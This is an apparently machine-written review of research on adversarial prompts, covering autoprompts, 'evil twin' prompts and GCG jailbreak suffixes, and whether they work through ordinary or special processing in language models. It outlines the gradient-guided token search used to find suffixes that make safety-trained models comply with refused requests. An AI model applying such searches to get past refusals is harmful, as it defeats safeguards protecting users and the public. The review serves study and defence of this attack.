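# Do adversarial prompts exploit how language models read text in general, or a special weakness?

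## What are adversarial prompts, and what is in dispute about them?

An adversarial prompt is an input built to make a language model produce an output that the model's makers or users do not want. Some are ordinary sentences that a person wrote. Others come from search algorithms and often look like gibberish.

Gibberish prompts found by search can be harmless. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for a string that would make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, respond as it does to "Describe the star formation process." The search returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". For comparison, they showed GPT-4 a hundred of the model's responses and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most English speakers would consider roughly the same request. Yet on a measure of how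 far apart two prompts' outputs are, where lower means closer, the garbled string scored 4.4 against the original and GPT-4's sentence scored 16.3.

Researchers agree that such strings work but disagree about why. The disagreement matters because the same kind of search also finds strings that make safety-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. If the model processes gibberish the same way it processes ordinary text, a developer who wants to stop these strings from working may have to change how the model handles language in general. But if gibberish works through internal pathways that ordinary text doesn't use, there may be specific pathways to find and block.

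### From prompt to continuation

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama, an open model family from Meta, has 32,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

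P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To generate a continuation, a program picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes the usual choices, which are to draw the token at random according to the model's probabilities or to always take the most probable one, called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives the same continuation whenever the prompt is the same, so if an experimenter deletes a word and the continuation changes, the deletion caused the change. However, the continuation doesn't show how much the probabilities changed. A deletion can lower the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing which token is picked, while a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens and alter the rest of the continuation.

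Today's language models are mostly transformers, and much of the later evidence concerns their parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the architecture around a running representation, known in the field as the residual stream. For each token position the network keeps a list of numbers, which starts out as a stored description of the token at that position (its embedding). Every layer then adds to the list twice:

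- Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold to the current representation.
- A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Each of its units responds to some pattern in the representation and, when active, adds its own fixed contribution. Researchers often compare these units to a memory in which the pattern is the key and the contribution is the stored value.

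*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for layer ℓ as h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ), where h is the running representation. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the representation into a score for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Because the components' contributions are added together, researchers can set one to zero and see how the output changes. This is one form of ablation, which also includes deleting, replacing or reordering tokens in the prompt.

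The end of the prompt also has a special role in the architecture. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the next-token probabilities come from the last one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) concludes that only the last position has access to the entire prompt. This is as true of English as of gibberish, so it would be unsurprising if the last token carried extra weight in both. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, because the identity of the last token may matter no more than the information attention brings in from earlier positions.

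### How the search works

Suppose the goal is a particular target continuation. The search tries to find the prompt that minimises

−log P(target | prompt)

If the target has two tokens and the current prompt gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the target's probability is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). A better prompt that gives them 0.9 and 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.33.

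Trying every prompt is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Nor can an algorithm slide smoothly downhill, as it does when training a network, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Gradient-guided token search gets around this by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in a token's embedding, and from that the algorithm estimates which substitutions would help. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a variant of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a popular algorithm of this family, in the following way:

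1. For each of the ten positions in the current prompt, list the 256 tokens that look most promising according to the gradient.
2. Draw 256 candidate prompts at random from these lists, each differing from the current prompt in one token.
3. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss, since the gradient's estimate for so large a jump is rough.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and repeat for up to 50 rounds.

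They discarded any search that had not reproduced the target continuation exactly by the end.

The search behind the star example uses the same method with a different target. Melamed and colleagues drew a hundred responses to the original request and looked for the prompt that made those responses, taken together, most probable. They started some searches from arbitrary tokens and others from GPT-4's guess. Starting from the guess worked much better, with the result coming closer to the original request than the guess itself in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. The star string probably came from a search that started with a guess, since "cation of stars" sits about where "creation of new stars" would be. Some of the readable words in a garbled prompt may therefore be left over from the starting text rather than found by the search.

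Neither objective includes a term for the prompt's form, so a fluent question and a string of fragments score the same if they make the target equally probable.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which equals the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Replacing only the last token with a bizarre one of probability 1/8,000 lowers the product to 1/64,000 and raises the perplexity to 40.

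Real machine-made prompts are far stranger than that. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human-written prompts with prompts found by a search on factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, the human prompts had an average perplexity of about 400 and the discrete machine-made ones about 30,000. The machine-made prompts still got the right answer more often, 46.1% of the time against 28.8%.

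KL divergence compares two probability distributions, here those of the outputs that two prompts elicit. For each possible output, it takes the log of the probability under the first prompt minus the log of the probability under the second. It then averages these differences, weighting each output by how often the first prompt produces it, so identical distributions give zero. If one prompt makes "yes" and "no" equally likely, and another gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the divergence from the first to the second is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence from the second to the first is about 0.37, so the order matters.

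A model has too many possible responses to list, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the divergence from sampled ones. The divergence is on a logarithmic scale, so the garbled string's 4.4 means that a typical response to the original star request is about 80 times less probable under that string. For GPT-4's sentence, at 16.3, the factor is about 12 million. These factors accumulate over all the tokens of a response, so even with the larger one, a reader could find answers to the two prompts interchangeable. The garbled string comes much closer to the original than GPT-4's sentence does, but its distribution of answers still clearly differs from the original's, so saying it elicits "the same answer" is a simplification.

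### Autoprompts, evil twins and jailbreak suffixes

Papers on adversarial prompts move quickly between several kinds of machine-generated prompt, and much confusion comes from assuming that a finding about one kind applies to all of them.

The broadest term is autoprompt, which means a token sequence that an algorithm found to elicit some target output. Many autoprompts are useful. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) tested RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, on judging whether film reviews were positive. This task involved no safeguard to defeat and no unwanted output. RoBERTa was right 85.2% of the time with the hand-written prompt "this movie was" followed by a blank, and 91.4% of the time when "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" replaced those words.

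An evil twin is an unreadable autoprompt that, like the star string, produces nearly the same output as a particular natural prompt. Despite the name, it is usually harmless too. Researchers can use evil twins to test whether a model produces nearly the same output in the same way when only the prompt changes.

A jailbreak suffix is an autoprompt that an attacker appends to a request so that a safety-trained model complies instead of refusing. The readable request stays in the prompt, so the suffix has to overcome the model's trained tendency to refuse it. Evil twins of innocuous requests don't have to overcome any such training. Most of the close analysis of individual tokens concerns evil twins and other harmless autoprompts, so applying its findings to jailbreak suffixes requires a further argument.

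Jailbreak suffixes don't have to be unreadable either. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) assembled 1,012 suffixes from five search methods. They point out that optimised suffixes can be fluent enough to weaken detectors that look for high perplexity. Any explanation of jailbreak suffixes therefore has to cover the fluent ones too.

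### A short history

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted an earlier gradient method, HotFlip, to find short sequences that caused errors on almost any input. Placing "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A year later, Shin and colleagues used a variant of the same search constructively and coined the word "autoprompt". Gibberish prompts became a safety problem in 2023, when Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. According to Melamed and colleagues, its suffixes drew malicious output from open models such as Llama and also from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models in all this work are long out of date.

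### Three accounts of why they work

On the general account, language models process adversarial prompts the same way they process ordinary text. After an ablation study of individual tokens, Rakotonirina and colleagues concluded that autoprompts "emerge naturally from the way LMs process linguistic inputs in general". The idea has a precedent in the 2019 work by Wallace and colleagues. In one task, models had to decide whether a sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Adding the single word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the dataset, so the search had found a shortcut that the model had learned from normal examples. In a second task, answering questions about a paragraph, Wallace and colleagues could not explain the triggers by word associations alone.

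The special account holds that adversarial prompts work through mechanisms that ordinary text engages far less or not at all. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni found that human-written and machine-made prompts activated largely different feed-forward units, even when the output was similar. They suggested that the model had "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway" for unnatural language as a side effect of training.

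All three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also co-wrote the 2024 paper that favours the general account. The main change was the method. The earlier study looked at activity inside the network, while the later one altered the prompts and observed the output. Both sets of observations could be correct, in which case the disagreement is about what conclusions each supports.

The search account attributes the strange look of adversarial prompts to the search algorithm, which does not favour plausible text, rather than to the model. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) argues that minimising −log P(target | prompt) is an ill-posed problem because it leaves out how plausible the prompt is as text. It adds a second term, −log P(prompt), which penalises improbable prompts. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) likewise combines a score for the task with a preference for fluent instructions.

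This account explains where the strangeness comes from, but not what the network does with a strange string. It could be true alongside either of the other accounts. It does undercut the inference that a string that looks strange must work by a strange mechanism.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) addresses whether the strings also carry meaning of their own, using terms borrowed from an older debate about images.

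### Four claims to test

"Adversarial prompts exploit a general property of language models" is too vague to test as stated, because it combines at least four claims and someone could accept the first but reject the last.

1. The token-level regularities found in autoprompts also appear in ordinary text. If autoprompts depend heavily on their last token and tolerate the loss of some others, ordinary prompts should do so too. The claim would be in trouble if the same deletions, replacements and reorderings produced a clearly different pattern in ordinary text. A matching pattern would be weaker support than it sounds. A petrol car and an electric car both stop when someone removes a wheel, and that says little about their engines.

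2. The same internal components do the work. The telling result against this would be an ablation that disables autoprompts and leaves ordinary prompts intact. Merely finding different activity is not enough, since inputs with different contents will activate different units anyway. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, show how the two can come apart: a simple classifier could tell optimised prompts from natural ones by their internal activity, but in most layers, zeroing the features that distinguished them disturbed both kinds about equally.

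3. Ordinary or irrelevant readable text can steer models too. Here the damaging finding would be a class of outputs that gibberish reliably elicits and readable text does not, after an equally determined search for readable text. The second condition is hard to satisfy. A failed search may only mean that the algorithm was poor, and searching for fluent prompts is harder because there are far fewer of them.

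4. Developers cannot remove the weakness without harming ordinary processing. This is the boldest of the four and the one with the most practical weight. A modified model that resisted new searches run against it, while doing everything else as well as before, would refute it. Resisting a list of old strings would not be enough, because an attacker can always search again. Nor would a good filter settle the matter. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a detector that tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and raises an alarm when that uncertainty shifts. On LLaMA-2-7B it ranked a random attack above a random benign prompt about 88% of the time. That is useful for defence, but the detector only watches the model's predictions, and a suffix that slips past it meets the same model as before.

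## What do the individual tokens of a machine-generated prompt do?

We need to know what regularities autoprompts have before we can check whether ordinary text shares them. The most detailed account comes from Rakotonirina and colleagues, who presented the final version of their study in November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks. They deleted, replaced and reordered tokens in working autoprompts and recorded which changes made the prompts fail.

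The researchers took sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had a model continue each one by greedy decoding. They left out text that the model had memorised, since a model may complete a memorised passage from almost any distinctive fragment. Then they searched for an autoprompt, a string of ten tokens that produced the same continuation word for word. Their main model was Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. Searching on a model of that size is slow, so they collected only 208 triples, each made of a natural prompt, its continuation and an autoprompt. The natural prompts averaged about 39 tokens and the continuations about eight. They repeated the tests on two other Pythia models and on three models from OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. The six models range from about one billion to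 12 billion parameters, and one of them is instruction-trained.

Each target was the model's own continuation of a Wikipedia passage, so these autoprompts only had to elicit text that the model already writes in some ordinary context. But an attacker often wants text that the model would hardly ever write.

### Measuring how far a continuation moves

To compare continuations before and after a change, Rakotonirina and colleagues used BLEU, a score from research on machine translation that counts shared runs of words. It takes the share of single words in the new text that also occur in the original, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

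BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where the penalty lowers the score if the new text is shorter than the original. Identical texts score 1.

In one example, replacing a token changed "tropical climate of the Caribbean." to "tropical climate of the island of Jamaica." Counting the full stop as a word, five of the eight words in the new version match. The second "of" doesn't count, because the original has only one. Three of the seven pairs of adjacent words also match, as do two of the six triples and one of the five runs of four. The fourth root of the product of these four fractions is 0.366, and the reported value is 0.36.

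A replacement counted as having a strong effect if BLEU fell below 0.2, and a moderate effect if it landed between 0.2 and 1. These labels describe changes in wording rather than meaning. One replacement turned "the establishment of a police force" into "the appointment of a police magistrate", which scored 0.19 and so counts as a strong effect, though most readers would call it a small change. A very low BLEU shows that the exact continuation is gone, but the new text may well be about the same subject.

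### Tokens the prompt can lose

The simplest way to test what a token does is to delete it. Rakotonirina and colleagues greedily removed tokens from autoprompts as long as the model's continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73.2% of the autoprompts for Pythia-6.9B, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so roughly a fifth of all tokens in that model's autoprompts could be removed. For OLMo-1B, it shortened 60% of the autoprompts, by an average of 1.9 tokens.

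The probable reason is that the search has to fill all ten slots. If seven tokens are enough to produce the target, the other three slots still need a token, whether it is a sensible word or a stray bracket.

This explains some of the gibberish. Among the pruned tokens, 46.6% were non-linguistic, compared with 24.1% of those kept. But about four times as many tokens were kept as pruned, so around two thirds of the non-linguistic tokens remain. Pruning makes an autoprompt shorter and somewhat cleaner, but usually not readable.

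Other gibberish prompts are about as fragile as these figures suggest. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found that removing or replacing a single random token broke over 70% of the successful 20-token prompts they built for two families of chat model.

### The last token

One position is almost never prunable, and that is the last. It's also where autoprompts look most like language. Here are some endings that Rakotonirina and colleagues print, with the continuations they produced:

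| End of the autoprompt | Start of the continuation |
|---|---|
| deep intuitive | understanding of the human condition |
| learning technical | skills to protect herself and others |
| pursuing Somerset where | he was arrested and imprisoned |
| Johann Born evenublished | a book on the subject |

The join reads naturally in every case, however broken the text before it is. "Intuitive understanding" and "technical skills" are common word pairs, and even the fragment "ublished" functions as "published".

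Deleting the last token also moves another token into the last position, so the deletion test slightly mixes the effect of losing a token with the effect of shifting position. Replacing a token leaves the others in place, and the replacement test shows a similar pattern, with tokens becoming easier to replace the further they are from the end.

Melamed and colleagues checked this independently in their 2025 paper, using 17 open models of up to three billion parameters and a small model they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens. They removed each token in turn and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. In a typical prompt, one token had an outsized effect and most of the others had little. In the models without instruction training, that token was most often a punctuation mark, usually at the end. For example, their search for a twin of "Tom was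 nice and they played together in the grass." produced a list of words that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "waved glanced dancers." Removing the final full stop gave a divergence of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for "Bee", the next most influential token.

A full stop marks the end of a sentence but has no subject matter, so it can't be what makes the model write about Tom. Without it, the model would still be in the middle of a sentence about dancers instead of starting a new one, and nearly every likely next token would change. The size of the last-token effect therefore partly reflects how strongly grammar constrains the next word. It doesn't show that the last token carries most of the information in the prompt.

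The architecture alone doesn't guarantee that the identity of the last token matters so much, so something the model learned in training must contribute. Chang and Bergen (2025) offer a candidate in *Bigram Subnetworks*. A bigram prediction is a guess at the next token from the current one alone, as if the model could see only "technical". To find out whether large models contain a small part that makes such predictions, they froze the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. They then trained a mask to set as many weights as possible to zero while the remaining ones reproduced the bigram probabilities of English web text.

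About ten million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave predictions whose surprisal (the negative log-probability of each token) correlated at 0.96 with that of true bigram predictions. The subnetwork is mainly in the first feed-forward layer, and removing it from the fully trained model made the model's predictions drastically worse. These models therefore seem to start with a guess based on the current token and refine it using the rest of the context. If larger models work the same way, ending an autoprompt in "technical" makes "skills" more likely before any other token has an effect.

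Chang and Bergen didn't run autoprompts through their subnetworks, so the link to the last-token effect is a plausible guess. Even if it is right, it would explain little of an eight-token continuation, because a bigram prediction covers only the first token. That token then becomes the last one, and the process starts again. Whatever leads the model to one particular ending has to be in the autoprompt's other nine tokens.

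### Key tokens and fillers

To find out what the earlier tokens contribute, Rakotonirina and colleagues took tokens that had survived pruning and tried the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each one's place, noting which replacements kept the continuation exactly the same. They found at least one such replacement for 76.4% of the tokens. The mean number of these replacements was 302.8 and the median was 15.

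The large gap between mean and median comes from a minority of tokens, the fillers, that can each be replaced by a huge range of others. A filler's substitutes tend to have nothing in common with it or with each other. The most widely usable substitutes include numbers, surnames and word fragments, such as "105", "Moore" and "ator". Key tokens have few substitutes or none. The fewer substitutes a token has, the closer in meaning they generally are.

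Some tokens can be replaced with any of hundreds of unrelated ones but cannot be deleted, possibly because these fillers keep the other tokens in position. Deleting a filler brings its neighbours together, which can fuse two word fragments into a new word, and shortens the distance between every earlier token and the end of the prompt. Replacing it has neither effect. This explanation would be easy to test by comparing fillers between word fragments with fillers between whole words.

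Rakotonirina and colleagues describe fillers as tokens that the model ignores. That description fits the extreme cases, but the median token has only 15 acceptable replacements among the 10,000 candidates, so a typical token in an autoprompt is much closer to a key token than to a filler. The test also changed one token at a time, so it doesn't show that a prompt would still work if several fillers changed at once.

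An earlier experiment seems at first to contradict the existence of fillers. In their first paper on evil twins, Melamed and colleagues expected a few tokens to determine the output and the rest to be safe to ignore. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word. In Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 (a small open model from Microsoft), almost all of the replacements changed the output, so they concluded that their hypothesis was wrong.

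The two results are closer than they look. Melamed and colleagues tried one substitute per position, while Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 and counted a success if any of them worked. The studies also used different measures, and a greedy continuation can stay the same while the probabilities behind it shift. Replacing a filler may therefore still change what a model writes when it samples its output at random.

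### Does the order matter?

The order of the tokens in an autoprompt matters, even when the last token stays in place. Rakotonirina and colleagues had expected autoprompts to work roughly like a list of keywords plus a well-chosen last token, so that the order of the keywords wouldn't matter. But when they shuffled all the tokens of autoprompts for Pythia-6.9B, the average BLEU fell to 0.03, and when they shuffled all but the last token, it fell to 0.06. The difference is statistically reliable, as is the difference between keeping the last token in place and keeping some other token in place. So the last token does have a special role, but keeping it in place prevents almost none of the drop in BLEU.

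They suggest that autoprompts contain short sequences that have to stay together. The most obvious are words that the tokeniser has split into pieces, which shuffling scatters. Autoprompts also show some sign of natural word order. For one of the smaller Pythia models, they looked at neighbouring pairs of tokens (leaving out the last position) that also occur in the model's training data in either order. In 61.5% of cases, the autoprompt used the more common order. Chance would give 50%, so the tendency is real but modest, and it leaves much of the damage from shuffling unexplained.

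BLEU measures overlap in wording and ignores meaning, and an eight-word continuation rarely stays the same after any change to the prompt. A score of 0.03 rules out the idea that the set of tokens fixes the exact continuation regardless of order. The set might still fix the subject while the order fixes the wording. Comparing the continuations by topic before and after shuffling the tokens would help test this.

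### Reading an autoprompt token by token

The following autoprompt, which Rakotonirina and colleagues print as an example of a harmless replacement, shows how far these categories go. It consists of "champ241", an end-of-text marker and then:

GE 1870ista" Japanese dance art

The model continues with "form that was popular in the late 19th century." Working back from the end:

- "art" is the last token and makes the natural pair "art form" with the first word of the continuation.
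- "dance" comes just before it. A dance is the sort of thing that goes in and out of fashion, so it probably helps with "popular", though the printed example doesn't test this.
- "Japanese" looks like the most informative word in the prompt. Yet replacing it with "rick" leaves the continuation exactly the same, so in this prompt it behaves like a filler.
- "1870" is the only visible source for "the late 19th century" and is almost certainly a key token.
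- "champ", "241", the end-of-text marker, "GE", "ista" and the quotation mark have no apparent connection with the continuation. They may be prunable or they may be fillers. Nothing about their appearance would tell a reader which.

About three of the ten tokens account for everything a person can recognise in the output. Readers can misjudge which words matter, since "Japanese" is meaningful but makes no difference to the output.

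In another example, key tokens behave a little like words in a sentence, each making its own contribution to the meaning of the whole, a property linguists call compositionality. The model continues the autoprompt "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" with "to sell it to pay off her debts."

| Replacement | New continuation |
|---|---|
| "Anne" becomes "Im" | to sell it to a wealthy collector. |
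| "creditors" becomes "()" | to take a break from her work and go for a walk. |

Removing "Anne" from the prompt removes both "her" and the debts from the output, even though "creditors" is still in the prompt. Removing "creditors" removes the debts and the sale but leaves "her". The debts therefore depend on both words, perhaps because the model mentions a debt only when there is a debtor. If so, the tokens don't just contribute separately to the output. The model combines them into something like a situation, even though the prompt has no grammar to show who owes what to whom.

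Many printed cases are less clear-cut. In the Caribbean example, the token "Card" changed to "Allen", and neither has anything to do with islands. The prompt already contained "Jamaica". The replacement seems to have changed which of two continuations the model favored, both of which the prompt already supported.

### Can people tell which tokens matter?

The four researchers also tested whether they could judge which tokens mattered. They looked at autoprompts with their continuations, labelled individual tokens as important or unimportant, and compared the labels with the results of the replacement test. As expected if their judgement was good, the tokens they labelled important had fewer substitutes, with a median of 2, compared with 35 for the unimportant ones.

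Much of that difference could come from a simple rule of calling words important and symbols unimportant, so they also split the tokens by type. The medians were 2 and 23 among tokens that look like language, and 13.5 and 83 among non-linguistic tokens. The labels therefore carry information beyond whether a token is a word. The means for all tokens are proportionally closer, at 163.4 and 372.2, which suggests that the labellers called a fair number of real fillers important, as most people would with "Japanese".

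This is weaker evidence of readability than it may seem. The labellers had designed the study and knew what they were looking for. More importantly, they could see the continuation. It's easy to pick out "Greece" as important once you know the output mentions the Greek Orthodox Church. Rakotonirina and colleagues specify that experts can identify the influential tokens "a posteriori". Predicting what the model will write from a new autoprompt alone would be much harder, and it's unclear whether anyone could do it.

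### Why do these tokens suffice?

These tests explain much of why autoprompts look the way they do. Some tokens are there only because the search had to fill ten slots. Others fill a position that many other tokens could fill equally well. A few clearly relate to the subject of the continuation, and the last token leads into its first word. None of this requires a hidden language or token meanings specific to the model.

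It is much less clear why a particular string works. All the categories come from analyzing prompts that had already succeeded. "Key" and "filler" describe what happened when someone replaced a token, not what the model did with it. A shuffled autoprompt has the same key tokens and fillers as the original but nearly always fails, so the categories alone don't explain why the original works. In an early version of the paper, Rakotonirina and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say why disturbing the tokens before the last one has such a strong effect, or which tokens are likely to be prunable.

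A full explanation would let someone build a working autoprompt without running a search. They would choose a last token that pairs naturally with the first word of the target continuation, add two or three words on the subject, and fill the remaining slots. The shuffling results suggest that most prompts built this way would fail, and that the search finds arrangements nobody yet knows how to specify in advance.

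The results may also not hold for other searches, because Rakotonirina and colleagues used only one version of one search algorithm and always asked it for ten tokens. They expected other gradient-based searches to give similar prompts, but noted that this needs checking. A search for longer prompts might leave more unneeded tokens, and one that could also delete tokens might leave almost none. The study's tests, however, work on any prompt, including one that a person wrote.

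## Does ordinary text respond to the same changes in the same way?

Ordinary text responds in broadly the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same deletions, replacements and shuffles to the natural prompts in their dataset as to the autoprompts. They again found prunable tokens, fillers, key tokens and a last token that matters far more than the rest, and they took this as evidence that autoprompts exploit how models read text in general. But ordinary text tolerates much more deletion than autoprompts do, and some other researchers found that machine-made prompts break more easily. The argument also has a gap, because a model may process two prompts differently even if they respond to a change in the same way.

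### Repeating the tests on Wikipedia text

The natural prompts were the Wikipedia passages whose continuations the autoprompts reproduce. With Pythia-6.9B, the same pruning procedure shortened more than 99.5% of them. The average passage shrank from 39.0 tokens to about 15, a loss of 61%.

One passage ends "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continues "of which would come from the Treasury." Deleting "the Government for" leaves "appealed to additional funding, a third", which is no longer good English, but the continuation stays the same. Apparently "funding" is enough to lead the model to mention the Treasury, or an earlier part of the passage had already made the subject clear, though most readers would have picked "Government" as the word responsible.

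Some pruned passages lose only modifiers and remain grammatical, but many others read like telegrams. The transition from prompt to continuation generally still reads naturally, as it does in autoprompts.

Deletions included at least one of the last ten tokens in 95% of the passages, so they were not limited to the start, where they would be unsurprising because the tokens are far from the continuation. The last token was hardly ever deleted, and the contrast between it and the other tokens was even sharper than in autoprompts.

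The table shows the results for all six models. Each cell gives the figure for autoprompts first, then for natural prompts. The average number of tokens lost includes prompts that lost none.

| Model | Prompts shortened | Tokens lost | BLEU, all tokens shuffled | BLEU, last token kept in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% / 99% | 1.2 / 21.9 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73% / over 99% | 1.9 / 23.8 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
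| Pythia-12B | 86% / 100% | 2.9 / 23.8 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.05 |
| OLMo-1B | 60% / 100% | 1.2 / 23.4 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| OLMo-7B | 60% / 100% | 1.2 / 24.0 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% / 92% | 0.4 / 21.4 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.02 |

Every model shows the same broad pattern, but the two kinds of prompt differ greatly in the share of tokens they can lose. For Pythia-6.9B, natural prompts lose 61% of their tokens and autoprompts lose 19%.

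The gap is widest for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the instruction-trained version of OLMo-7B. After instruction training, the share of autoprompts that could lose a token fell from 60% to 27%, while the share of natural prompts fell only from 100% to 92%. With 115 autoprompts for one model and 104 for the other, the drop for autoprompts is too large to be chance. This suggests that instruction training makes autoprompts more brittle and leaves natural prompts about as robust as before, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

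The replacement test on the pruned passages also gave results similar to those for autoprompts. Tokens were easier to replace the further they were from the end, and the passages contained both key tokens and fillers. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that numbers and surnames often work as substitutes in autoprompts because the continuation may depend on there being some quantity or name at that point, but not on which one. That explanation fits ordinary text at least as well. A model could easily continue a passage about a Mr Moore in the same words if his name were Smith.

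When the pruned passages were shuffled, the models no longer produced the original continuation. For Pythia-6.9B, the average BLEU was 0.02 when all the tokens moved and 0.03 when the last one stayed in place. That small difference is statistically reliable, as is the equivalent difference for every other model except OLMo-7B-Instruct.

### Influence scores

In their 2025 paper, Melamed and colleagues also ran their token-removal test on natural prompts, with a similar result. The test gives token i in a prompt p an influence score of

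sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ)

where p₋ᵢ is the prompt with that token removed. As in the optimised prompts, the top-scoring token was far ahead of the others, and the most influential tokens were mainly punctuation marks and nouns.

The paper prints four natural prompts with their twins. The first two pairs come from the small model trained on children's stories, and the other two come from Pythia-1.4B.

| Natural prompt | Its two most influential tokens | The twin's two most influential tokens |
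|---|---|---|
| Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | full stop (14.8), "Tom" (7.7) | full stop (16.2), "Bee" (2.8) |
| Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed. | full stop (17.8), "Bob" (1.1) | exclamation mark (14.0), "Timothy" (2.6) |
| Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | full stop (4.0), "Construct" (2.0) | "?)." (3.7), "URL" (2.7) |
| At around 10:30 a.m., | ".," (7.8), "m" (1.5) | "$)," (2.8), "detectives" (1.3) |

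Scores aren't consistently more concentrated in the top token for either kind of prompt. In the sentence about Tom, the full stop scores about twice as much as the next-highest token, compared with six times as much in the twin. For Bob, the ratio of the highest score to the next is 17 in the natural sentence and about five in the twin.

Each twin also ends like its original, with a full stop or exclamation mark where the original has a full stop, and a comma where the original has a comma. The search was more or less bound to find such endings, because the text that usually follows a full stop is quite different from the text that usually follows a comma.

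The same thing happens in the study by Rakotonirina and colleagues. One of their passages ends with a critic's name followed by "of Slant Magazine wrote," and an opening quotation mark. Its autoprompt is gibberish but also ends in a quotation mark, because both prompts continue with the same quoted verdict on a film. Two prompts with the same continuation need endings that lead into the same first word, so some of the resemblance at the end of the prompt comes from how researchers build the pairs. It would appear even if the model handled everything before the last token in completely different ways.

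### Findings that machine-made prompts are more fragile

Several researchers have reported that changes disrupt machine-made prompts more easily than natural ones. The strength of this evidence against a similarity between the two depends on what each study compared.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) tested how well RoBERTa-large judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The machine-made prompts were ten tokens found by the AutoPrompt search. On CommitmentBank, a collection of short texts, shuffling those tokens cut accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling the manual prompt cut it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. The paper concludes that machine-made prompts depend more on word order than manual ones do.

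However, apart from the two sentences to compare and the blank for the answer, the manual prompt contained only a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, with no English instruction. The researchers had also fine-tuned the whole model on 200 examples to use this prompt, while the AutoPrompt tokens had to work in a model that nobody had trained for the task. With the manual prompt, most of the information about the task was therefore in the model's weights. The model still had 94.6% accuracy with all three punctuation marks deleted, so shuffling them probably couldn't have lowered accuracy much.

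On MNLI, a larger and more varied dataset, shuffling reduced both prompts' accuracy by about a tenth. But the AutoPrompt tokens' accuracy was only 37.7% before shuffling, and guessing among three labels would get about 33%, so it could fall only a few points before reaching chance.

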